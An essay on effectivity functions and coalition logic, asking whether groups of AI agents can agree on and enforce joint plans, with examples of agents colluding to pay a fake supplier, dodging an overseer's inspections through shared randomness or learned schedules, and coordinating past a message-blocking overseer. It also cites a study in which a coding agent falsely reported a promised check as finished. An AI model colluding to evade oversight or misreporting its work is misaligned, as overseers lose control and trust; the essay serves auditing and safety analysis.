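# The assumption that coalitions of AI agents can coordinate and enforce joint strategies

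## What it means for a group to be able to force an outcome

In game theory, an effectivity function lists the outcomes that each group of participants in a procedure could force by acting together. Game theorists devised it to study committees, elections and legal rights, and logicians and computer scientists later adopted it to reason about systems in which several programs act at once. Anyone who knows a procedure's rules can work out its effectivity function without knowing what the participants want. But the definition assumes that the members of a group can settle on any joint plan open to them and hold one another to it. It is far from obvious how often groups of AI agents can do this.

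Suppose a company hands its purchasing over to three AI agents. The first files purchase requests, the second approves them on the manager's behalf, and the third releases money from the budget. The payment system sends money only when it has a request, an approval and a release. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into the architecture of agent systems, uses this kind of purchase as its example of "all-of" authority, where every party has a veto. The three agents can pay a fake supplier if they act together, but no one or two of them can do it without the rest.

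That last sentence could mean three things. It might mean only that the payment system would accept the three actions if they arrived. It might also mean that the agents would manage to coordinate those actions, or that they would get the money out even if somebody tried to stop them. The formal definition combines the first and third readings. It requires that the actions exist and that they work whatever anyone else does.

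Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) chooses actions, uses tools such as a payment interface, and exchanges messages with people and other agents. An agent may aim at something it is unable to do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how these agents interact, describes an agent as a system that forms intentions and issues actions, which the host system then permits or denies. An overseer is the person or system that watches the agents' messages and actions. Some overseers can also intervene, for instance by freezing a payment.

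### Game forms and joint strategies

A game form consists of a finite set N of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set S of possible outcomes, and an outcome function o that assigns an outcome to each combination of one strategy per player. Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, describe a game form loosely as the game and its rules without regard to the agents' preferences. A game is a game form together with each player's ranking of the outcomes.

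The purchasing case is a small game form. It has three players, each with two strategies, "sign" and "withhold", and two possible outcomes, "pay" and "refuse". If all three players sign, the outcome is "pay". The other seven combinations of strategies lead to "refuse".

If one player moves after watching another, the second player's strategy is a complete plan of replies, one for each move the first player might make. Kroupa and Teheux set out this construction, which lets a game form describe step-by-step procedures as well as simultaneous choices.

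A coalition is any set of players, whether or not they have agreed to anything or even met. A single player counts as a coalition, as does the set of all players and, for mathematical convenience, the empty set. A joint strategy for a coalition is one strategy for each member. Any two of the three purchasing agents have four joint strategies, and all three together have eight.

### Two ways of being effective

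Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, gives the definition that most later work uses. A coalition C is alpha-effective for a set X of outcomes if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X no matter what the other players do:

X ∈ E(C)  if and only if  ∃s ∀t : o(s, t) ∈ X

Here s stands for a joint strategy of C and t for a joint strategy of everyone outside C. The order of the quantifiers means that C must first fix a single s that succeeds against every t, including the t that opponents would choose if they knew s. The effectivity function E assigns to each coalition all the sets X for which that coalition is effective.

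We describe a group's power using sets of outcomes because a group can often rule some outcomes out without being able to choose which of the others happens. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini give an example in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. There are three outcomes: both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, or each at a different concert. By choosing Bach, the first player rules out both being at Stravinsky, but can't determine which of the other two outcomes happens. So a single player is effective for {both at Bach, different concerts} and for {both at Stravinsky, different concerts}, but for no single outcome. The two players together are effective for each of the three outcomes.

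In the purchasing case, the coalition of all three agents is effective for {pay}, and each agent alone is effective for {refuse} by withholding. With an overseer who can freeze any payment, the three agents are no longer effective for {pay}, because the overseer can defeat their joint strategy. The overseer alone is also effective for {refuse}.

Reversing the quantifiers gives a second notion. A coalition is beta-effective for X if, for each thing the others might do, it has a joint reply that leads into X:

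∀t ∃s : o(s, t) ∈ X

A beta-effective coalition may fit its plan to what the others are doing. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, explains that an alpha-effective coalition can assure itself of a result independently of what the others do, while the others cannot effectively prevent a beta-effective coalition from getting the result. Every alpha-effective coalition is also beta-effective, because a joint strategy that works whatever the others do is a good reply to each of their strategies. But a beta-effective coalition is not always alpha-effective, since it may need different replies to different strategies.

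In an example from *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998), the difference between alpha- and beta-effectiveness is whether the coalition sees the other player's choice before it moves. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has to wear one. Let X be the set of outcomes in which the colours match. If they dress at the same time, player 2 is not alpha-effective for X, because whichever shirt player 2 puts on, player 1 might be wearing the other colour. But player 2 is beta-effective for X, because player 2 has a matching shirt for whichever one player 1 wears. Peleg then considers a version in which player 2 dresses after seeing player 1. "Copy player 1" is now a single strategy that always produces a match, so player 2 is alpha-effective for X.

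A similar case arises when an overseer can inspect only one of two payment channels each day, and two agents must both use the same channel to move any money. If the agents choose a channel without knowing the overseer's choice, no joint strategy guarantees them an uninspected transfer. If they learn the overseer's choice first, they can guarantee one by using the other channel.

Aumann worked with payoffs and allowed players to randomise. In that setting, alpha- and beta-effectivity coincide when there are only two players, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. They differ in the shirt example because it involves neither payoffs nor randomising. With three players, they can differ even in Aumann's setting. He constructed a game in which two players can always find a reply that leaves each of them with at least zero, whatever the third does, but no joint strategy fixed in advance guarantees them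 that much. He suspected that beta-effectivity might be the more important notion, although alpha-effectivity seems more natural at first. Later writers on effectivity functions have mostly used the alpha version. Pauly uses it, as do Kroupa and Teheux, and "effective" has that sense here.

### A majority vote among three players

A majority vote between two options is small enough to work out in full. Pauly defines it for any odd number of voters, to rule out ties. With three voters, 1, 2 and 3, each votes for "pay" or "refuse", and the option with at least two votes wins.

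Voter 1 alone cannot force "pay", because the other two might both vote "refuse", and for the same reason voter 1 cannot force "refuse". The only set for which voter 1 is effective is the trivial one that contains both options. Voters 1 and 2 together can force "pay" by both voting for it, and voter 3 can do nothing about it. They can force "refuse" in the same way. The names of the voters make no difference, so the complete effectivity function is:

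E(∅) = E({1}) = E({2}) = E({3}) = { {pay, refuse} }

E({1, 2}) = E({1, 3}) = E({2, 3}) = E({1, 2, 3}) = { {pay}, {refuse}, {pay, refuse} }

Beta-effectivity gives the same list, because it requires a group to have a winning reply to every way the others might vote. A single voter who sees how the others have voted can decide the result when they split, but not when they agree.

Besides "all-of" authority, *SARC* describes an "any-of" rule, under which the authority of any one qualified party is enough. The table lists the single outcomes that a coalition can force under each rule. The players and their strategies stay the same, and only the rule that turns the three choices into an outcome changes.

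| Coalition | Majority vote | All three must sign | One signature is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | none | none |
| Any one agent | none | refuse | pay |
| Any two agents | pay, refuse | refuse | pay |
| All three agents | pay, refuse | pay, refuse | pay, refuse |

The smallest coalition that can get money out has two members under majority vote, three under the all-of rule and one under the any-of rule. *SARC* warns system designers not to let a workflow fall back on the any-of rule unless someone has decided that it should. The last column shows why, since under that rule each agent can pay the fake supplier alone.

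### Where the notion came from

The idea comes from cooperative game theory. Peters and Sudhölter (2012), in *Bezalel Peleg*, a survey of Peleg's publications, credit a 1960 paper by Aumann and Peleg with explicitly formulating alpha- and beta-effectiveness. Aumann had published a paper on cooperation in infinitely repeated games in 1959, and in 1961 he connected that work to beta-effectiveness.

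These papers needed a way to say when an arrangement is stable. The core of a game is the set of outcomes from which no coalition will break away. For Aumann, a coalition will break away if its members prefer another outcome and can secure it for themselves. The second condition is effectiveness. Because Aumann measured outcomes by their payoffs, his description of what a coalition could achieve still included the players' interests.

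In voting theory, Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg's *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) used effectivity functions to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a committee. For each coalition and each set of alternatives, the function specifies whether the coalition can force the final choice to come from that set. Moulin and Peleg then looked for effectivity functions that, held fixed, leave the committee with a stable choice whatever its members' preferences.

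Around the same time, Peter Gärdenfors proposed much the same structure as a theory of rights. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) explains that a group has a right to a set of social states if the law entitles the group to have the final state lie in that set. Peleg illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Angelina may stay single, marry Edwin, or marry the judge. She alone is effective for staying single. Angelina and Edwin together are effective for their marriage. Edwin alone is effective only for not marrying Angelina, which leaves open whether she marries the judge. This description does not depend on whom Angelina loves, and a good account of her rights should not. Peleg's model assumes that everybody knows the rights, while preferences may be private.

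Pauly turned the notion into a formal language, Coalition Logic, first in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) and then in the journal version, *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002). The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can bring about a state in which φ holds. Each state has its own game form, whose outcomes are also states, so formulas can be nested. For the three purchasing agents, [{1, 2, 3}]paid is true and [{1}]paid is false. The nested formula [{1, 2}][{3}]paid means that agents 1 and 2 can bring about a state in which agent 3 can make the payment alone. This is useful to check in a system whose agents can pass permissions to each other.

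Pauly's legislative example shows how much a static head count can miss. A body of six members has two versions of a law before it. A subcommittee of members 2, 3 and 4 decides by majority which version to put forward, and then all six vote, with member 1, the chairman, breaking ties. If the body rejects the proposal, the subcommittee proposes again. Consider four coalitions of three members:

- {1, 2, 3} can enact either version, or keep the process going forever.
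- {1, 4, 5} can make sure that some law passes, or that none does, but cannot choose the version.
- {2, 3, 4} can keep either version off the floor, but cannot guarantee that anything ever passes.
- {4, 5, 6} can do none of these things.

All four have three members. Their power differs because of where in the procedure those members sit.

Pauly wrote in 2001 that this kind of analysis centres on what groups can achieve, "independent of what they prefer to achieve". He acknowledged that predicting what agents will actually do also requires their preferences. *Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power and inability, still uses the same formula to define what a coalition can enforce.

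### Why it appeals to someone auditing AI agents

An auditor of a system of language-model agents can learn the game form from the configuration, which lists the tools each agent can call, the approvals each action needs, and the actions the overseer can block. The agents' goals are harder to determine because they come from training and aren't recorded in any file. They may also shift with the instructions an agent receives, and an agent's own account of them is weak evidence. A method that needs only the game form is therefore very attractive.

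The overseer who can freeze any payment is effective for {refuse} whether the three agents are honest, one of them has picked up a strange goal, or one is following instructions that an outsider planted in an invoice. The auditor doesn't have to work out which of these is the case. Likewise, if the company removes the overseer, the three agents are effective for {pay}, whatever their intentions.

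In outline, the auditor would pick the harmful outcomes and check whether each coalition is effective for them. Ten agents form 1,024 coalitions, counting the empty one, but the auditor can skip many of these because adding members to a coalition never takes away an outcome it could already force. The auditor only needs to find the smallest dangerous coalitions.

Security engineers have a similar concern. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for assigning permissions to collaborating agents, addresses the problem that many systems give every agent all of a user's permissions, however narrow its job. One agent's error can then expose every service the user has access to. In terms of effectivity functions, each agent in such a system is effective for nearly anything the user could do. Narrow permissions take that power away from individual agents but leave open how much of it two or three agents could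 regain by acting together.

*AuthorityLens* (2026) comes closest to the coalition question. It compares agent systems by how much authority they hold and how that authority is divided among participants. In a coding tool, these might be the user who approves requests, the assistant that executes them, and a second language model that reviews them. The paper distinguishes two ways of adding agents. They look alike from outside, but only one increases the number of agents that must act together. In the Gemini system it examines, adding review by a second model divides authority more finely without changing the total. In OpenCode, two configurations with different workflows and permission settings agree outcome by outcome, so an auditor who compared only the settings would have reported a difference between them.

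## What the definition takes for granted

An auditor who finds that the three purchasing agents are effective for {pay} will probably write that they can pay the fake supplier. This is an inference. The premise is that some joint strategy guarantees the outcome, and the conclusion is that the group can bring the outcome about. For a group of agents, the conclusion only follows if five conditions hold:

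1. The members have agreed on one joint strategy, which takes more than having the same goal.
2. Each member has the information that its part of the strategy calls for.
3. If the strategy is random, the members share the random signal that keeps their actions in step.
4. Each member is willing to play its part.
5. Something keeps the members to the plan if one of them would rather drop it.

None of these appears in the formula for alpha-effectivity.

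Some groups do not need all five. A single agent does not need to agree with anyone. When all three purchasing agents must sign for a payment, only one joint strategy leads to it, so agents who want the payment and know the rule know to sign. If there were two payment channels and all three agents had to use the same one, they would have to agree on which to use. Shared randomness matters only when the strategy is random, as when two agents evade an inspector by choosing their channel with a shared coin toss that the inspector cannot see. An agreement needs no enforcement if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it even without outside punishment.

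Information matters mainly in procedures with several steps, because a strategy is then a plan of replies, and an agent can't reply to a move it didn't see. But it can also matter in a single step. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) points out that Coalition Logic assumes complete information, and gives the example of a safe that only agents who know the code can open. Suppose the code is 4719 and nobody interferes. Every agent that can reach the dial has the strategy "dial 4719", which opens the safe. By the definition, each of them is therefore effective for opening it, including those who don't know the code.

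Some logicians state the assumption explicitly. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010) supposes that each coalition has a "virtual supervisor" who receives everything the members observe and already know, and directs their actions for as long as the coalition exists. Using an effectivity function amounts to assuming such a supervisor for every possible group, even one whose members cannot exchange messages.

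### How the axioms carry the assumption

Goranko and colleagues list five axioms that the effectivity function of any game form satisfies. Three are routine. A group that can force a set of outcomes can force any larger set that contains it, no group can force the empty set, and every group can force the set of all outcomes. The other two, superadditivity and N-maximality, are about what groups gain by acting together.

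Superadditivity concerns two coalitions C and D with no member in common:

if X ∈ E(C) and Y ∈ E(D), then X ∩ Y ∈ E(C ∪ D)

In the proof, C plays the joint strategy that guarantees X and D plays the one that guarantees Y, so the outcome lies in both sets. Neither sub-group needs to know that the other exists. Superadditivity therefore assumes coordination within C and within D, but hardly any between them. Goranko and colleagues describe superadditivity as the assumption that disjoint coalitions can combine their choices freely.

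Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue that this assumption is too strong. If two people are in a room with one chair, either can sit, but they can't both sit. Similarly, two purchasing agents might share a budget of £100 and have two invoices for £80 each. Agent 1 can pay the first invoice and agent 2 can pay the second, but the budget doesn't cover both.

One reply is that an agent's real action is an attempt. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) credits the logician Marek Sergot with observing that superadditivity holds for attempts, since two people can always try at once. But agent 1 is then no longer effective for paying its own invoice, because agent 2 might spend the budget first. Li and Ju object that every joint action then counts as available, which makes availability trivial. Their objection is fair in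 the case of people and chairs, but weaker for software agents, which submit requests that a host system accepts or rejects. An auditor can rely on superadditivity when modeling actions as requests, but not when reading "may pay invoices" off two permission files and adding the results together.

Superadditivity also implies that adding members never weakens a group. Suppose C is effective for X, and D joins. D is effective for the set S of all outcomes, as every group is. So C and D together are effective for X ∩ S, which is X. Baston and Capretta list this monotonicity in membership among the consequences of the axioms in *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*. Li and Ju keep it even in their minimal logic, which drops superadditivity and N-maximality. The property is hard to dispute under the definition, since a strategy of C's that worked whatever the newcomers did still works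 when they join.

In practice, though, new members expect to be consulted. Under majority vote, agents 1 and 2 have enough votes to release money. If they bring in agent 3 and decide to act only when all three agree, they still have the votes, but agent 3 can now block them. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) measured something similar in teams of language models where one member knew more than the rest. The teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert's performance, even when told who the expert was, and larger teams did worse. Every team had an easy joint strategy, which was to let the expert answer and have everyone else repeat it, but the models compromised between their views instead. Compromising did make the teams harder for a malicious member to mislead.

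Other results are mixed. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) cites several findings that agents that do well alone can do worse as a team. It also notes that these studies score the team as a whole, which makes it hard to trace a failure to any one model. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes benefits of teams, since agents can check each other's work and divide up a long task. Whether an extra agent helps a real group depends on the task and can't be determined from the axiom.

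N-maximality concerns the set N of all players:

if S∖X ∉ E(∅), then X ∈ E(N)

E(∅) contains the sets that the outcome must fall in whatever anyone does, so the premise is that nothing rules X out. In that case some combination of strategies leads to X, and all the players together can force X by playing that combination.

Chance is one problem for the axiom that all the players acting together can guarantee any possible outcome. In an example from Li and Ju, two players each throw a die and the higher number wins. Player 1 might win, but the two players together can't guarantee it. Theorists often respond by counting nature as a player. The axiom then holds, but the group of all players includes nature, and the other players can't coordinate a plan with it.

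Coordination is a bigger problem. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 language-model agents try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a number, and the group could agree on any of these. The agents had no stake in which number won, could all message each other, and had 50 rounds. They would have succeeded every time if everyone had taken agent 1's number and voted to stop. But only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and many of the others ran out of time. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The models were small, and the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion one. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested agents that did have a stake in the outcome, and found that most open models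 could not reach consensus unless the whole group could communicate. With only local communication, most did no better than agents moving at random.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game in which some of the agents were malicious. A classical theorem guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists if the total number of agents is at least 3B + 1, where B is the number of malicious ones, so the honest agents have a joint strategy that produces agreement whatever the others do. With 15 honest agents, this holds for up to seven malicious ones. But with only two malicious agents, the honest agents agreed in between zero and eight of ten runs, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's answers. Anand and Pappas then made each honest agent discard the B highest and B lowest numbers it received before choosing, and all ten runs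 succeeded at every level of randomness. The malicious agents only pushed towards the extremes, which is what this filter removes, and the model was very small. Still, with the same model and the same game, the agents did far better once the researchers had fixed part of the strategy for them.

Stronger models have trouble with harder tasks. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same software. The agents worked in separate copies and could send each other messages. The researchers had already written a combined solution that passed every test, so a successful joint strategy existed. Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers read 50 failures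 and attributed 32% to agents not doing what they had promised. One agent promised a check at particular lines of code and reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent had nothing to gain from breaking its promise, so even agents with the same goal may need something to keep them to a plan.

An effectivity function doesn't show how hard it is for a coalition to coordinate on a joint strategy or enforce it. When the number of possible outcomes is finite, a construction by Baston and Capretta turns any effectivity function that satisfies the five axioms into a game form. In this game form, each agent names a coalition it wants to join, a goal that this coalition could force, an outcome that meets the goal, and a number. A coalition takes effect only if all its members name that coalition and the same goal. The numbers determine one agent, whose chosen outcome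 stands if it is compatible with the goals of the coalitions that took effect. For infinitely many outcomes, Goranko and colleagues found an effectivity function that satisfies all five axioms but belongs to no game form.

Suppose that in the majority vote, agents 1 and 2 want "pay" and agent 3 wants "refuse". In an ordinary vote, agents 1 and 2 win by each voting for "pay", even if neither knows about the other. In the constructed game, if agent 1 names the coalition {1, 2} and agent 2 names {2, 3}, no coalition that could force "pay" takes effect, and the result is "refuse" if the numbers select agent 3. The two games have the same effectivity function, but agents 1 and 2 need much more coordination in the constructed game.

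### Binding agreements

Cooperative game theorists made this assumption on purpose. A binding agreement is one that its members cannot break, because something outside the game enforces it. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* gives the usual distinction: a game is cooperative if the players can make binding agreements before they play, and non-cooperative if they have no way to enforce them. Game theorists commonly trace this definition to Harsanyi's *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966), which calls a game cooperative when the players' commitments are fully binding.

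A prisoners' dilemma in *Coalitions* (Humphreys 2008), a review for political scientists, shows how much the agreement contributes. Two prisoners each choose whether to keep quiet or give evidence. If both keep quiet, each gets 1/3. If both give evidence, each gets 0. If only one gives evidence, that prisoner gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each does better by giving evidence whatever the other does, so both do and get 0. Yet the pair is effective for the outcome in which both keep quiet.

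If the prisoners can sign an enforceable contract to keep quiet, they get 1/3 each. If they can sign one under which a public coin toss decides who keeps quiet and who gives evidence, they get 1/2 each on average. Humphreys stresses that the cooperative approach solves a different game, in which contracts are possible, rather than finding a new solution to the same game. An auditor who assumes that two agents can adopt any joint strategy has made the same switch, and should be able to say what serves as the contract.

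Humphreys restricts the word "coalition" to agents under an externally enforced agreement because, he argues, "'self-enforcing' agreements can be fully analyzed without reference to coalitions". If every member already prefers to do its part, studying individual choices is enough to explain what happens. He accepts that his definition leaves out groups that coordinate without an enforcer. This is a large omission for AI agents, since a group with no contract may still do harm together.

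Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, are also open about what they assume. In the case of firms that might form a cartel, they presume that the deal can be enforced and survey whether the firms would reach one, given that each might do better by standing aside. When they turn to whether such deals are efficient, they also assume complete information. They therefore study agreement while holding information and enforcement fixed, whereas an effectivity function holds agreement fixed as well.

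John Nash wanted to avoid this assumption. In what became known as the Nash programme, theorists must derive cooperation from individual choices. They treat offers, threats and promises as moves in a larger game and work out whether self-interested players would reach the deal. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* contrasts two ways of getting cooperation. In the first, which it traces back to Nash's work of 1953, a designer has the authority to replace a bad game with a better one. In the second, the players choose to make conditional commitments before play starts. For example, a prisoner might commit to silence on condition that the other has done the same, but something still has to make that commitment binding.

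For a group of AI agents, the programme would mean including the message channels, shared files and logs in the game form, then showing that the agents would use them to agree on a plan and keep to it. This analysis is more convincing, but it requires knowing the agents' preferences, which an auditor using effectivity functions does not need to know.

### Possibility and ability

The best defence of the definition is that it describes what a group's position permits, not what the group will do. In Li and Ju's sense, an action can be available to a coalition even if the coalition doesn't know about it, doesn't want to perform it, or would break the law by doing so. Ray, in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, similarly introduces the characteristic function, the usual starting point of cooperative game theory, as a description of the possibilities open to every coalition. Two shareholders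 who together hold 60% of the votes can replace a company's board even if they have never met or can't stand each other, because their power to do so comes from the company's constitution.

This seems right about willingness, but a definition meant to describe a group's position has no good reason to leave out the other conditions. Whether two agents have a channel between them is as much a fact about the system as the rule that both must sign. So is whether they can see each other's actions, whether they share a source of random numbers, and whether anything penalises a broken promise. An auditor can look up many of these facts in the same configuration files as the permissions.

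Suppose an auditor of the majority-vote system reports that agents 1 and 2 can release money without agent 3. The company would see this as a fault in the permissions and could fix it without knowing whether the two agents would ever collude. If the company then requires all three agents to sign, the auditor can report that no two agents have a joint strategy that releases money, however well they coordinate. Both findings rely only on reading effectivity as potential.

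But the audit of the majority-vote system might also list as a safeguard that agents 1 and 2 can stop a fraudulent payment. The effectivity function supports this claim equally well, since their two votes to refuse would block the payment. Suppose, though, that agent 1 notices an invoice is forged, agent 2 doesn't, and agent 1 has no way to tell agent 2. Agents 2 and 3 vote to pay, and the money goes out. The company was relying on agents 1 and 2 to stop the payment, and for that they both needed to know about the forgery and have an agreed plan. In the report on releasing money, "can" meant that an outcome was possible, but for a safeguard the company needs it to mean that the agents are able to bring the outcome about.

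Investigators use the word in another way when they look back at what a group did. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion among language-model agents, examines the agents' messages and actions together. It also needs to establish what would have happened if some agents had acted differently and the rest had acted the same. This is a much weaker condition than alpha-effectivity, which requires a joint strategy to work whatever the others do. If a payment passed by two votes to one under majority vote, and agent 1 voted for it, agent 1 alone could have stopped it. But agent 1 is not effective for {refuse}, because the other two agents could both have voted to pay.

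## Agreeing on which joint strategy to play

Two agents run on separate machines and cannot communicate. Each sees the same two buttons, which look identical, and the software shuffles their order separately for each agent. The agents succeed if both press the same button. Two of the pair's four joint strategies work, so the pair is alpha-effective for success. But neither agent has a reason to prefer either button, so each can only guess, and they succeed half the time.

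The two agents succeed only one time in ten because all ten buttons work, which gives them ten winning joint strategies to choose from. If only one button worked and both agents knew which, they would always succeed. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a player who chooses at random among n options has a 1/n chance of matching the other player, whatever the other does, and that no other way of choosing guarantees a better chance.

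How much this matters depends on whether the agents can try again. If a mismatch has no consequences and they keep guessing, they have a 99.9% chance of matching at least once in ten tries. If an overseer suspends both agents after the first mismatch, their chance stays at one half.

The problem is easy to miss in an effectivity function. Goranko and Jamroga (2012), in *State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games*, describe two players who move a token around a triangular board. On each turn, each player either pushes or waits. Player 1 pushes to the right and player 2 to the left. Goranko and Jamroga write that if the two cooperate, "they control the game completely", which is true by the definition. The token moves right only if player 1 pushes while player 2 waits. But it stays where it is if both push or both wait, so players who haven't settled on one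 of these will sometimes move it by accident.

Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, observes that Coalition Logic and its extension to many-step procedures, Alternating-time Temporal Logic (ATL), bypass such coordination problems, apparently by assuming that coalition members can communicate with perfect reliability.

### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which it is

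Take again the agent that can reach the safe's dial but hasn't been told the four-digit code. It knows that some code will open the safe, but not which. Let w range over the situations that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one, here the 10,000 possible codes. The two kinds of knowledge differ in the order of the quantifiers, just as alpha- and beta-effectiveness do:

knowing that a winning strategy exists:  ∀w ∃s : s wins in w

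knowing which strategy wins:  ∃s ∀w : s wins in w

Logicians made part of this correction by restricting what counts as a strategy. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) uses a version of ATL for imperfect information in which an agent's strategy must prescribe the same choice in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. An agent that hasn't seen the code to a safe therefore can't use the strategy "dial whatever the code is", but it can still use "dial 4719", which happens to open the safe. What logicians call the *de re* reading of ability excludes such lucky guesses by also requiring the strategy to succeed in every situation the agent considers possible. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* credits this reading to Jamroga and Ågotnes. Under it, a coalition that would have to take a chance to achieve a goal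 does not count as able to achieve it.

Adding knowledge operators to ATL is not enough. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge had already done so in 2003, so that a formula could state that an agent knows it has a winning strategy. But the agent need not know which strategy wins, because the winning strategy may differ between the situations it considers possible. The formula is therefore true of the agent at the safe, even though that agent can't open it.

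### Whose knowledge counts

For a group, somebody also has to decide whose knowledge matters. Suppose two purchasing agents must submit matching forms through the same payment channel. There are three channels, red, blue and green, and both agents know that exactly one is open today. It is green. Three versions of the case differ only in what the administrator has told them:

| What the administrator did | Does their pooled knowledge identify the winning strategy? | Does each agent know it? | Is it common knowledge? |
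|---|---|---|---|
| Told agent 1 that red is closed and agent 2 that blue is closed | yes | no | no |
| Then told each agent privately that green is open | yes | yes | no |
| Then announced it to both agents together | yes | yes | yes |

In the first version, agent 1 is undecided between blue and green, and agent 2 between red and green. Together they have enough information to work out the answer, but neither has done so. Logicians call this distributed knowledge. In the second version, both agents know that "both use green" succeeds, but agent 1 doesn't know that agent 2 knows it.

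All three readings require one joint strategy that wins in every situation in a set, but the set differs. For distributed knowledge, the set contains the situations that no member can rule out. For individual knowledge, it contains those that at least one member cannot rule out. For common knowledge, it also contains situations that one member thinks another might consider possible, and so on along chains of any length. The set grows from each reading to the next, so the strategy has to win in more situations.

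An auditor should not always require common knowledge. If a failed form has no consequences, the private messages are enough, because each agent knows that green is the only channel that could work and submits there. If a form that arrives alone triggers an alarm, agent 1 may well hold back because, as far as it knows, agent 2 is still choosing between red and green. The distributed reading is much weaker and makes sense only if the members can talk before they act or something like the virtual supervisor combines what they know.

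Agents can have common knowledge of a winning strategy without agreeing to play it. In the two-button case, it can be common knowledge that both agents pressing the first button would work, and that both pressing the second would too, yet neither agent knows which button the other will press. Logicians have therefore looked for definitions of joint ability that take this into account. *A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities under Strategy Commitments* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) proposes a logic for this purpose. One approach in this literature lets each member discard options that are never better than another and sometimes worse, then repeat the process with the remaining options. The group counts as able if every combination of the surviving options succeeds. Two agents who have each privately learned that green is open pass this test when a failed form carries no penalty. The agents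 in the two-button case fail it because neither can discard a button.

### The coordinated-attack problem

If messages always arrived, agents that can talk could solve the problem by having one of them name a button. In 1978, the computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the problem of coordinating when messages may be lost. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first distributed-systems problem to be proved unsolvable, and it comes up in databases and networks, where machines have to act together within a fixed time over an unreliable channel.

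In the usual story, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. They win if both attack and lose badly if only one does, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn". If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends an acknowledgement. If that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B can't be sure that A received it. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* explains that each further pair of acknowledgements adds only one level of "A knows that B knows", so the generals never reach common knowledge.

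A cleverer exchange of messages doesn't help. Suppose some procedure never sends one general in alone but sometimes leads both to attack. Among the cases in which they attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message must have been delivered, because the generals started without any plan to attack. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without learning whether it arrived, and so would also have attacked if it had been lost. The other general would then have attacked too, because the procedure never sends one in alone. So both would have attacked with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest.

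Halpern and Moses proved in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that under any correct procedure, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also showed that when a channel may lose every message, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without communication. *Common knowledge revisited* combines the two results, which together imply that under a correct procedure neither general ever attacks. Better incentives would not help, because the generals already want the same thing and trust each other completely.

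The result depends on "correct" meaning that a lone attack never happens. Generals who accept a small risk of a lone attack can coordinate reliably. Suppose the enemy captures each messenger with probability 1 in 10, independently of the others. General A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks whether or not they arrive, and General B attacks if at least one arrives. Both attack 99.9% of the time, without common knowledge or any reply from B. If a joint attack is worth 1 to A and staying put is worth 0, A does better on average with this plan than by staying put as long as a lone attack is worth more than −999.

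This calculation requires a known rate of message loss. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the probability of a message getting through is often hard to specify in the situations the problem was meant to represent. An overseer who deliberately blocks messages does not block them at a fixed rate.

The generals can still almost always agree if the blocker can't read their messages. Suppose they exchange messages for R rounds. A secretly draws a random number k between 1 and R. Each general keeps a count, starting at 1 for A and 0 for B. Every message includes the sender's count, and A's messages also include k. A general who receives a message raises its count to one more than the count in the message, unless its own is already that high. At the end, a general attacks if its count is at least k. If every message arrives, both counts reach R and both generals attack.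 Whatever the blocker does, the counts never differ by more than one, so the generals act differently only if k equals the larger count. The chance of that is at most 1/R, or 1% with 100 rounds. The blocker can still prevent a joint attack by stopping every message.

For software agents, the uncertainty is often whether the others have read a message rather than whether it was delivered. An agent that posts a plan in a shared file is in General A's position until it learns that the others have read it. Agents that want to conceal their plans must also agree on a hidden code, possibly without a private channel.

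### Focal points

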